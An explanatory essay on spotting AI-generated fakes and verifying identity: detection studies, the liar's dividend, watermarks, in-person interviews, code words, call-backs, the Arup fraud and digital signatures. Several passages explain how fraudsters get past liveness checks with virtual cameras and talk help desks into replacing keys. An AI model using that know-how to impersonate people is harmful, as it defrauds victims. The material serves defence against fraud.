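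Readers seem to do no better with text. PsyPost describes an experiment in which AI-written debate answers differed measurably in style from politicians' real ones. For example, the AI-written answers used more abstract nouns. These differences did not lower readers' ratings of the answers' authenticity.

### Why people call real recordings fake

Only the two editions of the speech game show a change over time, but participants in every study rejected a good deal of genuine material. One reason is that the old signs of a machine have become unreliable. Bhatti and colleagues asked listeners to explain their answers. Many took an "um", a pause or a stumble as proof of a human speaker, although the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both the human and the machine voices. Others distrusted voices that were too smooth or clear, or thought a flat delivery must be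 artificial. Some human speakers sounded flat, and listeners took them for machines.

Some subjects also look artificial when they are real. Viewers in *Synthetic Realities* recognised only about 48% of genuine nature footage as real. In the study by Tan and colleagues, participants called 70.9% of fake receipts fake, but they also called 51.3% of real receipts fake. A fake receipt was therefore only about 1.4 times as likely as a real one to be called fake.

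A listener who knows that good clones are common should start with more doubt that a recording is real. But that doubt reduces belief in genuine recordings as well as fake ones, and someone with something to hide can take advantage of that.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a liar gains by being able to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, describes the theory that false denials become more persuasive as people learn how realistic deepfakes are.

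*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) mentions Jim Fouts, an American mayor who in 2017 called recordings of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. The researchers tested whether such denials work in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read a denial written by the researchers. One version stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

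Among participants who had read about the scandal, both denials raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations compared with silence. In the first experiment, the share who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. The denials mostly failed when participants had watched the scandal on video. Only the version that blamed opponents raised support, by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, after having no significant effect in February 2021.

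The results for text and video are not fully comparable because the denials differed. After a written report, the politician said the story was false, but after a video, the politician had to claim that someone had fabricated it. It is also unclear whether the denials worked by changing what people believed. They affected belief in the scandal inconsistently, so some participants may simply have rewarded a politician for fighting back.

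A newer experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, they rated the two politicians 4.39 and 4.07 after the false claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. The false claim also made participants more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

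Unlike the American experiments, this one had no group that saw the politician stay silent. An apology for being drunk at work confirms the allegation, so part of the gap may be due to the harm done by confessing. The paper's own analysis also suggests this, since only 0.20 of the total 1.22-point difference was explained by the belief that the video was manipulated. The experiment shows that lying can help a politician more than apologising, but not whether it helps more than saying nothing.

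The experiments had ended by early 2024, before the current video generators appeared. In a summary for Brookings, an American think tank, Schiff and colleagues suggest that false claims of deepfakes may work better as awareness of the technology grows. Nobody has yet repeated the experiments to test that prediction.

Even an honest claim that some images are fake can cast doubt on genuine footage. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how the French president responded to riots in October 2026 by accusing foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest. He did not say which images he meant, so anyone who wanted to dismiss real footage of the violence could cite him.

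### Software detectors

Software can pick up traces that people cannot perceive. A typical detector is a neural network that has learned from many recordings labelled real or fake. In the detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game, a network called Wav2Vec 2.0, already trained on large amounts of speech, turns the sound into numerical features. A second network, AASIST, then looks for patterns in those features that separate synthetic speech from real. Such detectors give each recording a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a recording counts as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings.

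This detector was right 94.5% of the time in 2026, against 95.5% for the detector in the 2021 study. It did worse on two newer types of generator, with 83.7% accuracy on systems that build speech piece by piece, much as chatbots build text, and 84.7% on diffusion systems, which start from noise and refine it. Even these figures may overstate its accuracy. The detector was trained partly on public data, and most of the fakes in the game came from public collections, so its training data may have included fakes from some of the same generators.

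Shykula and colleagues tested nine video detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces. They measured the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real video, for which guessing yields 50%. One detector fell from 94.3% on an older test to 49.8% on the new videos, and the best of the nine scored 69.7%. Some did worse than guessing on particular generators. One scored 13.6% on clips from Grok Imagine, which means it usually gave the real video a more suspicious score than the fake.

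Retraining the best detector on clips from one recent generator raised its score on Grok Imagine from 66.5% to 96.8%, but its score on another generator, Kling 3.0, stayed at about 70%. Retraining it on clips from a different generator lowered its average score. The owner of a detector therefore needs to know roughly which generators forgers are using, and forgers can switch to others.

People and software make different mistakes. Viewers caught 76.5% of the Grok Imagine clips that defeated several detectors, while some detectors did fairly well on the LTX 2.3 clips that viewers could not tell from real footage. Tan and colleagues found something similar when they tested four general-purpose AI models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on their pictures. None of the models called any of the 200 real photographs fake, although they may have seen some of them in training because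 the photographs came from public sources. On average, the models caught only 5.9% of the pictures from the best generator. It is therefore good evidence when such a model calls a picture fake, but very weak evidence when it calls one real, since a real photograph is only about 1.06 times as likely to get that answer as a picture from that generator. The models also tended to miss the same pictures, so asking four of them is little better than asking one. Their errors were largely unrelated to people's errors, so a person and a model make a more useful pair than two models.

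### When fakes are rare

A detector that is wrong about 5% of real recordings and 5% of fakes has a likelihood ratio of 19, far better than any human result above. If one upload in 1,000 is fake, 100,000 uploads include 100 fakes. The detector flags 95 of them, along with 4,995 genuine recordings, so about 98% of its alarms are false. The table shows how this changes with the share of fakes. Its last column assumes a new generator whose fakes the detector misses half the time.

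| Share of fakes | Flagged recordings that are fake | Cleared recordings that are fake | Cleared recordings that are fake, new generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 5% | 34% |

When fewer than one recording in 20 is fake, most of this detector's alarms are false. Fakes may well be that rare in court at present. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) notes that few cases of deepfake evidence have come to light in the United States so far.

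The last two columns also give the size of the liar's dividend, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines as the probability that a recording is fake, given that it has passed whatever check the viewer applies. When half of all scandalous recordings are fake, a politician caught on a genuine one can claim a 5% chance that it is fake if the detector is good, and 34% if the detector has fallen behind.

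### Watermarks

Detectors search for traces that a generator leaves by accident. A generator can also add a watermark on purpose, by changing the pixels or sound in a pattern that is too faint for people to notice but that a matching program can recognise. Google's SynthID is a widely used example. In October 2026, OpenAI's Verify tool found a SynthID watermark in a popular video of an officer freeing a bear cub from a concrete highway barrier. According to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026), the watermark indicated that someone had made the video with OpenAI's tools.

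A readable watermark is strong evidence that an AI tool produced or processed the file, because camera footage is very unlikely to contain the pattern by chance. Retouching a real photograph with such a tool may also add a watermark, and someone could do this deliberately to discredit a genuine picture.

A missing watermark is no evidence that a recording is real if the suspected forger would have taken care to avoid one. Such a forger can choose a tool that adds no watermark. Three of the seven video generators in *DF26* are open-source models that the researchers ran on their own machines, and a forger could do the same. A missing watermark is then as likely on a fake as on a real recording, which gives a ratio of 1. If 60% of all fakes carried a readable watermark and no real recording did, the average ratio would be 1 / 0.4, or 2.5, in favour of the recording being real, but that average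 includes people who make bear videos for fun and don't care who finds out. Signed provenance marks genuine recordings instead, so a missing signature would begin to count as evidence of a fake once most genuine recordings carried one.

### What the tests leave out

Participants in these studies knew that they were looking for fakes, and about half of what they saw or heard was fake. People scrolling through a feed or answering the phone are less alert, so they probably accept more fakes and reject fewer genuine recordings. The players in the speech game also learned the right answer after each clip, whereas a clerk gets no such feedback after a phone call. The players' accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15 rounds.

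The two video studies removed the sound, so viewers lacked clues such as lips that don't match the words. The clips also mostly showed strangers, and the scam calls used generic voices rather than clones of anyone the listeners knew. A colleague or relative might notice phrasing the real person wouldn't use. But knowing the voice can also make a clone more convincing. Sarfraz and colleagues cite research by Barrington, Cooper and Farid in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. Even if listeners always recognised the real person, they would be only 1.25 times as likely to recognise a real voice as a cloned one.

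Examining a recording for longer doesn't seem to help much. In the study of photographs, the fastest fifth of answers took about 12 seconds and were right 72.0% of the time. The slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 60.6% of the time, presumably because people spent longer on the hard cases. Participants could not zoom in, search for the picture elsewhere or ask who had taken it.

In October 2026, a video appeared to show Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, collapsing face first as he arrived in Fiji. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Australian PM Collapsing, Falling Face First Into The Ground* (2026) reports that a detector rated the video 98.8% likely to be AI-generated. The fact-checkers also found an international news outlet's footage of the arrival, in which he did not fall. That footage would have been evidence against the video even if the detector had not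 been trained on that generator's output. A private phone call usually can't be checked this way because there is no second recording.

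## Meeting in person

A clerk who doubts a director's voice on the phone can walk down the corridor and ask the director in person. An employer that has only seen a programmer on video can invite the programmer to the office. Either meeting proves that a living person is in the room. The clerk or employer can ask that person unexpected questions and watch the response. They can also hold the person to account, because the police can arrest someone who is there.

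A meeting in person reveals more about a visitor's identity when the host already knows the visitor's face. A clerk who has known a director's face for years can identify the director on sight. An employer meeting an applicant for a programming job can compare the applicant only with a document and some video calls, so the visit shows that the applicant exists but reveals little about who the applicant is. A meeting also does not prove a visitor's legal name or honesty, or that the visitor's answers are their own.

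### Why attendance stays expensive

Generative models produce images, sound and text, which reach people through screens and loudspeakers. Two people in a room see and hear each other directly, so there is no signal for a model to fake, and an impostor has to send a human being.

Sending someone to a meeting does not get cheaper as computing power grows. Recruiting Headlines' *North Korean Cell Infiltrates U.S. Job Market With 167,000 Fake Applications* reports that the security firm Nisos traced more than 166,000 applications to one group of about 22 people, who won at least 76 job offers between late 2024 and September 2025. That is about 2,200 applications per offer, which is profitable only if each application costs almost nothing. If every application had required a visit costing $500 (an invented figure), the group would have spent about $1.1 million per offer.

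But employers invite only a few finalists, so a fraudster who passes the earlier stages remotely may need only two or three visits per offer. A programmer's salary easily covers the cost of those visits. Punishment, the r × L term in the earlier condition for when fraud is worthwhile, is the stronger deterrent, but an organiser abroad can avoid it by paying someone local to take the risk.

Such helpers can be cheap. In November 2025, the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from three Americans who had lent their identities to IT workers overseas between 2019 and 2022. The men kept the employers' laptops at home so that the workers seemed to be there, and two of them took drug tests in the workers' place. Together they received at least $59,000, about 5% of the $1.28 million that the employers paid in salaries. KnowBe4, which sells security training, describes young men who lend their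 identity for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars and can attend an interview or a drug test if the job requires one. Such low pay suggests that few of them expect to be prosecuted.

### The return of the in-person interview

*AI Is Forcing the Return of the In-Person Job Interview* (Smith, 2025) reported that Google, Cisco and McKinsey had restored or added face-to-face meetings with candidates. Recruiters mostly complained of candidates reading out answers from an AI tool off screen, while impersonation was rarer.

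Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wants at least one interview round in person to check candidates' skills, "just to make sure the fundamentals are there", according to Axios' *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots*. McKinsey asks its hiring managers to arrange at least one in-person meeting with candidates, according to Shibu (2025), *Major Companies Including Google and McKinsey Are Bringing Back In-Person Job Interviews*. Cisco is also concerned about identity. *How Cisco is leaning on recruiting and upskilling staff* (Fore, 2025) cites its head of recruitment on tighter background checks, which may include an in-person step.

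Many accounts of this trend cite a figure from Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm that surveyed 3,000 job candidates in the second quarter of 2025. Six per cent admitted that they had posed as someone else in an interview or had someone else pose as them. This figure would include impersonation without AI, but not candidates who only read a chatbot's answers from a screen.

Most of the other figures also come from organisations with an interest in the subject. Furey (2026) cites Gartner in *The Return to In-Person Interviews Is an Admission, Not a Strategy*, published on the website of Proof, which sells identity checks. Deloitte, a consultancy, repeats a count by the security company Pindrop. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) describes a survey by Greenhouse, and Tech Times UK's *It's Like an Autocue* (2026) describes one by the Institute of Student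 Employers.

| Figure | What it counts | Interest of the organisation behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of candidates (Gartner) | People who admitted to impersonation in an interview | Gartner sells employers advice on candidate fraud |
| One in four candidate profiles fake by 2028 (Gartner) | Nothing yet, as it is a prediction | As above |
| 72% of recruiting leaders (Furey, citing Gartner) | Those who say they interview in person to combat fraud | As above, and Proof sells a remote alternative |
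| 5% of clients in 2024, 30% in 2025 (Smith) | One Dallas staffing firm's estimate of clients that want in-person interviews | The firm earns its living from recruitment |
| One in six applications (Deloitte) | Applications to Pindrop that showed clear signs of fraud | Pindrop sells fraud detection |
| More than half of employers (Employment Practices Solutions) | Those that added an extra interview with a human | Greenhouse sells hiring software |
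| 92% of employers (Tech Times UK) | Those that suspected or confirmed any misconduct by applicants, including unauthorised AI use | The institute represents employers |

Gartner's prediction is about profiles, and one person can create thousands of them, so a quarter of all profiles could be fake even if nearly every human applicant were genuine.

Cisco has found that inviting candidates to meet in person can expose impostors. Its chief people officer, Kelly Jones, described candidates who reach the final stage and then "go quiet" when the company asks to meet them, according to The Interview Guys' job-advice article *72% of Companies Are Fighting AI Fraud With In-Person Interviews*. Other recruiters have noticed the same thing, according to *AI is Prompting Employers to Safeguard the Interviewing Process*, Van Slambrook's summary, written for an employers' association, of Smith's article.

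These anecdotes don't establish a rate, and genuine candidates also stop replying, perhaps because they have accepted another job. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 finalists are impostors, and that 80% of impostors and 10% of genuine candidates stop replying when invited to meet in person. The employer loses 40 impostors and 95 genuine candidates, so most of those who stop replying are genuine. But only 10 of the 865 who attend are impostors, which cuts their share from 5% to 1.2%. An employer can therefore put some trust in attendance without treating silence as proof of fraud.

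Meeting in person also protects genuine applicants from being mistaken for AI. *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates because they thought the candidates were AI. This is the share of recruiters who had made the mistake at least once, so it doesn't show how many candidates were affected.

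### Supervised examinations

Exams provide better measurements than the hiring surveys because researchers can compare results with and without supervision. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) analyses an economics course at Brown University. The 86 students averaged about 96 out of 100 on a take-home midterm. After the professor announced that the final would be in person and supervised, 27 students dropped the course or skipped the final. The other 59 averaged 48.8 on the final, compared with 95.7 on the midterm.

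A harder exam or nerves could explain the drop in the average, but they would mostly have left the stronger students ahead of the weaker ones. Topaz and Bahl estimate that the correlation between midterm and final scores should then have been between 0.4 and 0.7. It was 0.06, so a student's midterm score was almost useless for predicting how that student would do under supervision. They stress that AI use is only one possible explanation. A final that tested quite different knowledge could also have produced the low correlation, and the scores cannot identify anyone who cheated.

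The students who left resemble the candidates who went quiet at Cisco. According to press reports, about 22 of the 27 who left had perfect midterm scores, compared with 23 of the 59 who stayed. But even an honest student with a perfect score had a reason to leave, because the professor had warned that he might void the midterm and count the final for 80% of the grade.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, compares two types of question on a mathematics placement test that more than 400 American colleges use. Students can paste the word problems into a chatbot, but they have to solve the graph problems by manipulating a plot on screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time unsupervised students spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems, but it did not change among students supervised in person.

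The researchers also found that, relative to graph problems, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% without it. Anyone who relied on the unsupervised results would have concluded that students were improving when they were probably getting worse. The estimate of the fall is imprecise, ranging from 2% to 44%. Four of the five researchers work for the test's publisher.

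Exams can also be supervised remotely. Topaz and Bahl cite a study from before ChatGPT in which average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower when students were monitored by webcam. But Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) reports that the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body that sets its own examinations, moved most of them from remote supervision back to test centres from March 2026. ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, said that cheating methods had outpaced the safeguards, though Starling Insights notes that she conceded people cheat in person too.

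### Tests over video

Employers who cannot meet a candidate in person look for similar assurance in a video call. A liveness check tests whether a living person is in front of the camera rather than a photograph, a recording or a generated face. Some checks look for natural signs such as blinking, and others ask the caller to do something unexpected.

One common request is to move a hand across the face. A face-swapping program tracks the features of the person on camera and paints another face over them. When a hand covers the mouth, the program must separate the hand from the face, and a weak program smears the edge or draws lips over the fingers. Deloitte describes a security firm that unmasked a deepfake applicant partly because the applicant could not carry out this request.

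Tests such as asking a person on video to put a hand in front of their face become less reliable as generators improve. They rely on visible differences between real and generated video, and developers can train a generator to remove any difference they know about. Footage of people with their hands in front of their faces is easy to find for this training. Switching to a new gesture helps only for a while, because a generator that has learned how objects hide a face in general can handle gestures no tester has tried.

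The hand test then becomes weaker evidence, just as the director's voice did. If 95% of real candidates and half of all fakes pass, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9, but a failure is still strong evidence that the candidate is fake.

Many liveness checks also assume that the video comes from a camera. A forger can install a virtual camera, a program that plays any video the forger chooses and appears to the call software as a real camera. Checks for the glare of a screen or the flatness of a photograph then find nothing, because the forger never held a screen or photograph up to a camera. An employer could flash colours on the candidate's screen and look for their reflection on the face, but a program that reads the colours can add the reflection to the fake video. Evidence that the video came from a real camera has to come from the device itself.

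In 2022, SHRM's *How Technology Can Help Companies Tackle Job Seeker Fraud* recommended having candidates show photo identification beside their face, remove any earbuds and turn off filters. It acknowledged that a skilled scammer might still succeed. The card and the face arrive through the same video feed, so someone who controls the feed can alter both, and a match between them is little proof of identity.

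Some companies now run checks throughout a call instead of at a single moment. *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) names Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop as vendors of continuous detection. Pindrop's tools also check that the same person appears at every stage of hiring, which a single visit to the office cannot establish. But this check only catches a change of person, and generators such as OmniMate already keep one face and voice consistent through a conversation.

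### Credentials that store a meeting

A personhood credential lets someone reuse the result of one check many times. The holder can show a website that they are a real person with only one account there, without giving a name.

At enrolment, an issuer checks that the applicant is a living person who has no credential yet. The issuer then signs a credential, which the applicant's phone stores with a secret key. When a website requires proof, the phone computes a proof that the website can check without learning whose credential it came from. In a typical design, the proof includes a code that is the same each time the credential is used at that website but different at every other website. The website can therefore refuse a second account, but two websites cannot track a person by comparing codes.

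World, a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scans people's irises to stop anyone from enrolling twice. A device called the Orb photographs both and turns their patterns into a numerical code, which the system compares with the codes of everyone already enrolled. Enrolment is evidence that a living person whose irises were new to the system once stood in front of an Orb, but it is not evidence of who is holding that person's phone today.

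The holder can lend the phone, sell the account or let an AI program act through it, and a thief with the phone and its passcode can do the same. A credential therefore deters fraud only as much as its black-market price does. If one costs $30 (again an invented figure), 10,000 fake accounts on one platform would cost $300,000, which would deter most spammers. But a fraudster who wants one programmer's salary would need to spend only $30, because one credential is enough.

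Protecting privacy creates another gap. Each website sees a different code, so the group that Nisos traced could have used 22 credentials to send 22 applications to every employer on its list, and no employer could have noticed that the others had received them too.

Issuers can make selling a credential less attractive. If nobody can enrol twice, a seller gives up every future use of the credential, though people who expect no use for it will still sell it cheaply. An issuer could also demand a fresh face scan each time, but a scan over the internet has the same weaknesses as any other liveness check. Requiring holders to return in person every year would limit how long a stolen credential works, but everyone would have to make the trip.

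### Earpieces, stand-ins and witnesses who cannot travel

A genuine candidate may repeat answers that somebody else supplies through an earpiece. *Stop AI Fraud in Hiring*, a guide from the software vendor BambooHR, uses the term "proxy interview" for both this kind of coaching and the use of a stand-in. The coached candidate passes every check that a live person is present, so presence alone is no evidence that the answers are their own.

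An employer has more control over the room when it interviews a candidate in person than on a video call, where the interviewer sees only what the camera shows. In the office, the interviewer can ask the candidate to put away all devices, work at a whiteboard and explain each step. The Financial Times' *Why recruiters are making interviews ‘AI-free zones’* uses the phrase "AI-free zones" for interviews that exclude help from AI. A well-hidden earpiece could still defeat these measures, so how much the employer learns about the candidate's ability depends on how well it controls the room.

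A stand-in with a forged document can also appear in person and answer questions. Meeting them doesn't make the document any more reliable, but the authority that supposedly issued it can confirm whether it is genuine. That check would not have exposed the three Americans, who lent their real identities. In their case, the person who appeared was not the person who did the work. An employer could check for this by meeting a new programmer again after a month and asking about the code they had written.

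A witness in hospital may be unable to attend. A court officer or notary can go to the bedside, confirm who is there and make sure nobody is prompting the witness, while the lawyers ask questions by video. The lawyers then rely on the officer's or notary's honesty and care, as well as the video link.

Simply excusing people from attendance is riskier. ACCA still allows remote examinations for medical reasons or where no test centre is available. Suppose that, of 1,000 candidates, 20 honest ones cannot travel and 20 impostors claim they can't. Impostors are 2% of all candidates but half of those who sit the examination remotely, so the honest half come under suspicion too. Sending a supervisor to each of the 40 would avoid this but be expensive.

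### Access and privacy

The Interview Guys acknowledge that in-person interviews create barriers for people who have disabilities, live far from where most jobs are or cannot afford to travel. They suggest that employers pay for travel, hold interviews in several regions and require a visit only in the final round. They also argue that honest candidates lose jobs to fraudulent ones under the present system.

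Gartner found that 62% of candidates said they would be more likely to apply for a job if the employer required an in-person interview. That suggests most applicants don't mind the requirement, but we can infer little from it about the minority who cannot attend. Furey argues that remote hiring opened jobs to people who could not or would not relocate, and that employers should fix its weak identity checks instead of abandoning it. Proof sells such checks, but the point about access still holds.

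A conversation in a room need not leave a record, whereas remote checks often require a face scan or a copy of a passport that somebody could later steal. A person can replace a stolen passport but not an iris. In 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World, which scans people's irises to issue a credential, to stop collecting data there. World says it deletes the iris photographs from the Orb, its scanning device, and splits the encrypted codes among several institutions so that none holds a complete code. Those measures reduce the harm from a leak, but they do not help someone who objects to the scan and needs the credential to apply for work.

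## Secrets and keys agreed beforehand

If two people meet in person even once, they can agree on a secret that makes their later calls and messages harder to fake. A model can be trained on anything public about them, such as their voices or a dog's name, but not on a secret that appears in no recording or text.

### Code words

A code word is a secret that a family or office chooses in advance and that anyone making an urgent request by phone has to say. In *Deepfake Crypto Scams*, Stone (2026) recommends one for families as part of a routine based on official American advice about AI fraud.

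Suppose a family draws its secret word at random from a list of 8,000. A stranger with one guess has a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting it right, so if real relatives always remember the word, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 8,000. In practice, many families would choose the name of a pet or street that a stranger could find on social media.

Leaks also matter more than lucky guesses. If 2% of fraudsters have obtained the word and 90% of genuine callers remember it under stress, the ratio is only 45. A correct word would still raise the finance clerk's confidence in a payment request from 80% to 99.4%. If the caller doesn't know the word, the clerk's confidence would fall to 29%, which is a good reason to check further but not proof of fraud, since genuine callers sometimes forget.

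Saying a code word reveals it to anyone who is listening. People also write it in emails and group chats, where an intruder can search for it. In an office, everyone who handles payments has to know the word, and they still know it after they leave. A fraudster using a grandson's cloned voice can also tell the grandmother that he has forgotten the word and ask for a hint. She should wait for the caller to say it and never give hints, and the family should choose a new word after each use.

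### Call-backs

In a call-back, the recipient of a request hangs up and calls the supposed sender on a number obtained earlier from an independent source, such as a staff directory. An impostor with a perfect copy of the sender's voice would also need to be able to answer calls to that number.

Calling back on a number supplied by the caller provides no evidence, because a fraudster will give a number that an accomplice answers. The accomplice will confirm a false request as readily as the director would confirm a real one, so the confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 1. Callers can also falsify the number shown on the screen during an incoming call. A supplied link can likewise lead to a fake site. Stone describes a July 2026 FBI warning about AI-generated videos of a senior FBI leader. The videos urged people to report crimes on copies of the bureau's complaints website, which asked for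 payment details.

Calling a number obtained earlier can still reach a fraudster, who may have persuaded a phone company to move the director's number to another SIM card, or changed the number in a supplier's file weeks before asking for money. A clerk who receives a new number should therefore confirm the change by calling the old one. Even if the director confirms making the request, the account number may still be wrong.

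### The Arup fraud

In January 2024, a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a "confidential transaction" that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, according to Dezeen, a design magazine. The University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024) recounts that he suspected a phishing email until he saw and heard familiar colleagues on a video call. The call was fake, and it cost Arup HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million.

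*Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with HK$200 million* (Gangcuangco) reports that Baron Chan, a Hong Kong police officer, later said everyone the employee saw was fake. Police said the fraudsters had used publicly available video and audio, according to Business Insider India. The employee's 15 transfers went to five local bank accounts. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports that police learned of the fraud on 29 January, after the money had gone.

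The employee discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with Arup's headquarters, so a call there before the first transfer would very probably have stopped it. Arup said the fraudsters had not compromised any of its internal systems, according to *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*. If so, they had not tampered with its staff directory, and a call to the chief financial officer's usual number should have reached the real officer. Even a call right after the first of the 15 payments would have saved about HK$187 million if the payments were equal.

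A code word could have worked too, but the employee and the chief financial officer would have had to agree on one beforehand, and in a large company they may never have spoken. A call-back needs only a directory and a rule that requests must be checked this way, even those from senior executives. Without such a rule, a request for confidentiality gives the employee a reason not to call anyone.

### Losses reported to the FBI

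The FBI's 2025 Internet Crime Report, published in April 2026, was the bureau's first to count fraud involving AI separately. The bureau received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of nearly $893 million. In total, it received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Complaints that mentioned AI were therefore about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, compared with $21,000 across all complaints.

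According to Stone, investment scams accounted for $632 million of the losses linked to AI, while cloned voices of relatives in distress accounted for just over $5 million. A family code word therefore addresses only a small part of the recorded losses. It doesn't help against an investment promoter the victim has never met, because the two have no earlier secret or phone number to rely on.

Such counts miss victims who never report a fraud and those who don't realise that AI was involved. The FBI said its figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Losses in complaints linked to AI made up only about 7% of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". But some complaints may inflate the count, because victims can blame AI for what a human impostor did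 or mention it when it played only a minor part. The undercount is probably larger, since people are poor at recognising generated voices and faces.

The counts don't show how many frauds a call-back prevented either. A more relevant figure for call-backs is the $3 billion that IC3, the FBI's complaints centre, recorded for business email compromise in 2025. In this fraud, criminals typically pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. A call-back can expose them whether or not they used AI.

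### Digital signatures

A code word loses its value once the wrong person hears it. A digital signature lets someone demonstrate that they hold a secret without revealing it. It works in three steps:

1. **Making the keys.** The director's device creates two mathematically related keys. It keeps the private key secret, and the director gives the public key to anyone who may need to check a signature.
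2. **Signing.** The device reduces the payment order to a short number called a hash, which works like a fingerprint. Changing even one digit of the account number produces a different hash. The device then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature.
3. **Checking.** The clerk's computer calculates the hash of the order it received. It uses the public key to recover the original hash from the signature. If the two match, the signature is valid.

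A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, shows the arithmetic. The public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. Suppose the order's hash is 4. To sign it, the director's device multiplies seven 4s together, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The clerk's computer multiplies three 16s together, which gives 4,096, and also divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If a fraudster had changed the order and its hash were now 5, the remainder would not match it.

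Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the private key. Real keys are safe because it is easy to multiply two prime numbers but very difficult to find which two somebody multiplied, as AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains. In RSA-2048, a common version of RSA, the number to be split has 617 digits.

The clerk never holds the private key, so nobody can steal it from the clerk or trick the clerk into revealing it. The signature also covers the content of the order, whereas someone who overhears a code word can attach it to any request. A fraudster could still resend a genuine signed order, so each order needs its own number and the clerk needs to reject repeats.

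The public key, like the phone number in a call-back, has to come from a reliable source, because anyone can create a pair of keys and label them with the director's name. Web browsers rely on certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for which public key belongs to which website. A company can record an employee's public key when the employee joins. Manufacturers can also build keys into cameras and chips.

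### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone used the director's private key on this exact file, but the director may not have meant to sign it. A thief may have taken an unlocked phone, or malicious software may have displayed one order and signed another. The director may have approved thirty orders in a row without reading them.

Key theft limits how strongly a signature can count as evidence. If fraudsters have the director's key in one of every 1,000 attempts, a valid signature is at most 1,000 times as likely when the director authorised the payment as when a fraudster requested it (a likelihood ratio of 1,000). A longer key is harder to break mathematically, but it doesn't change that limit because it can still be stolen.

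It also matters who signs. If Arup's bank had required the deceived employee to sign each of the 15 transfers, he would presumably have done so, and every signature would have been valid. A signature would have exposed the fraud only if Arup had required the chief financial officer to sign his instructions, because the people behind the fake video did not have his key.

### Lost keys and help desks

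People lose phones and forget passcodes, so organisations need a way to restore their access. Usually, a help desk cancels the old key and registers a new one. An impostor who convinces the help desk can register their own key under an employee's name. Every signature they make with it will be valid, even though they haven't stolen a device or broken the cryptography.

Suppose one fraudster in 1,000 can steal an employee's key, but one in 50 can talk the help desk into replacing it. If these chances are independent, about one in 48 succeeds one way or the other, so the key's strong protection hardly matters. A help desk that recognises callers by their voice, date of birth or employee number relies on things a model can imitate or a fraudster can look up.

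The help desk can treat a request for a new key like a request for money. Calling the employee back may be impossible if the phone is missing, but the help desk can call the employee's manager on a number from the directory and ask the manager to confirm the request in person. It can also wait a day and send a warning to the employee's other devices. These checks keep honest employees locked out for longer, though they can avoid some of the delay by registering a spare key in advance and storing it safely.

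### Weaknesses that AI has found

A forger who finds a weakness in the mathematics of a signature scheme doesn't need a stolen key or a careless help desk. AI models now find such weaknesses. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (Leiden University, 2026) describes one in HAWK, a signature scheme by an international team that included Leiden researchers. The team designed HAWK to withstand quantum computers, which could break most current signature schemes if anyone builds one large enough. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering HAWK as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review.

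Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. One Anthropic researcher, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, gave the model occasional guidance.

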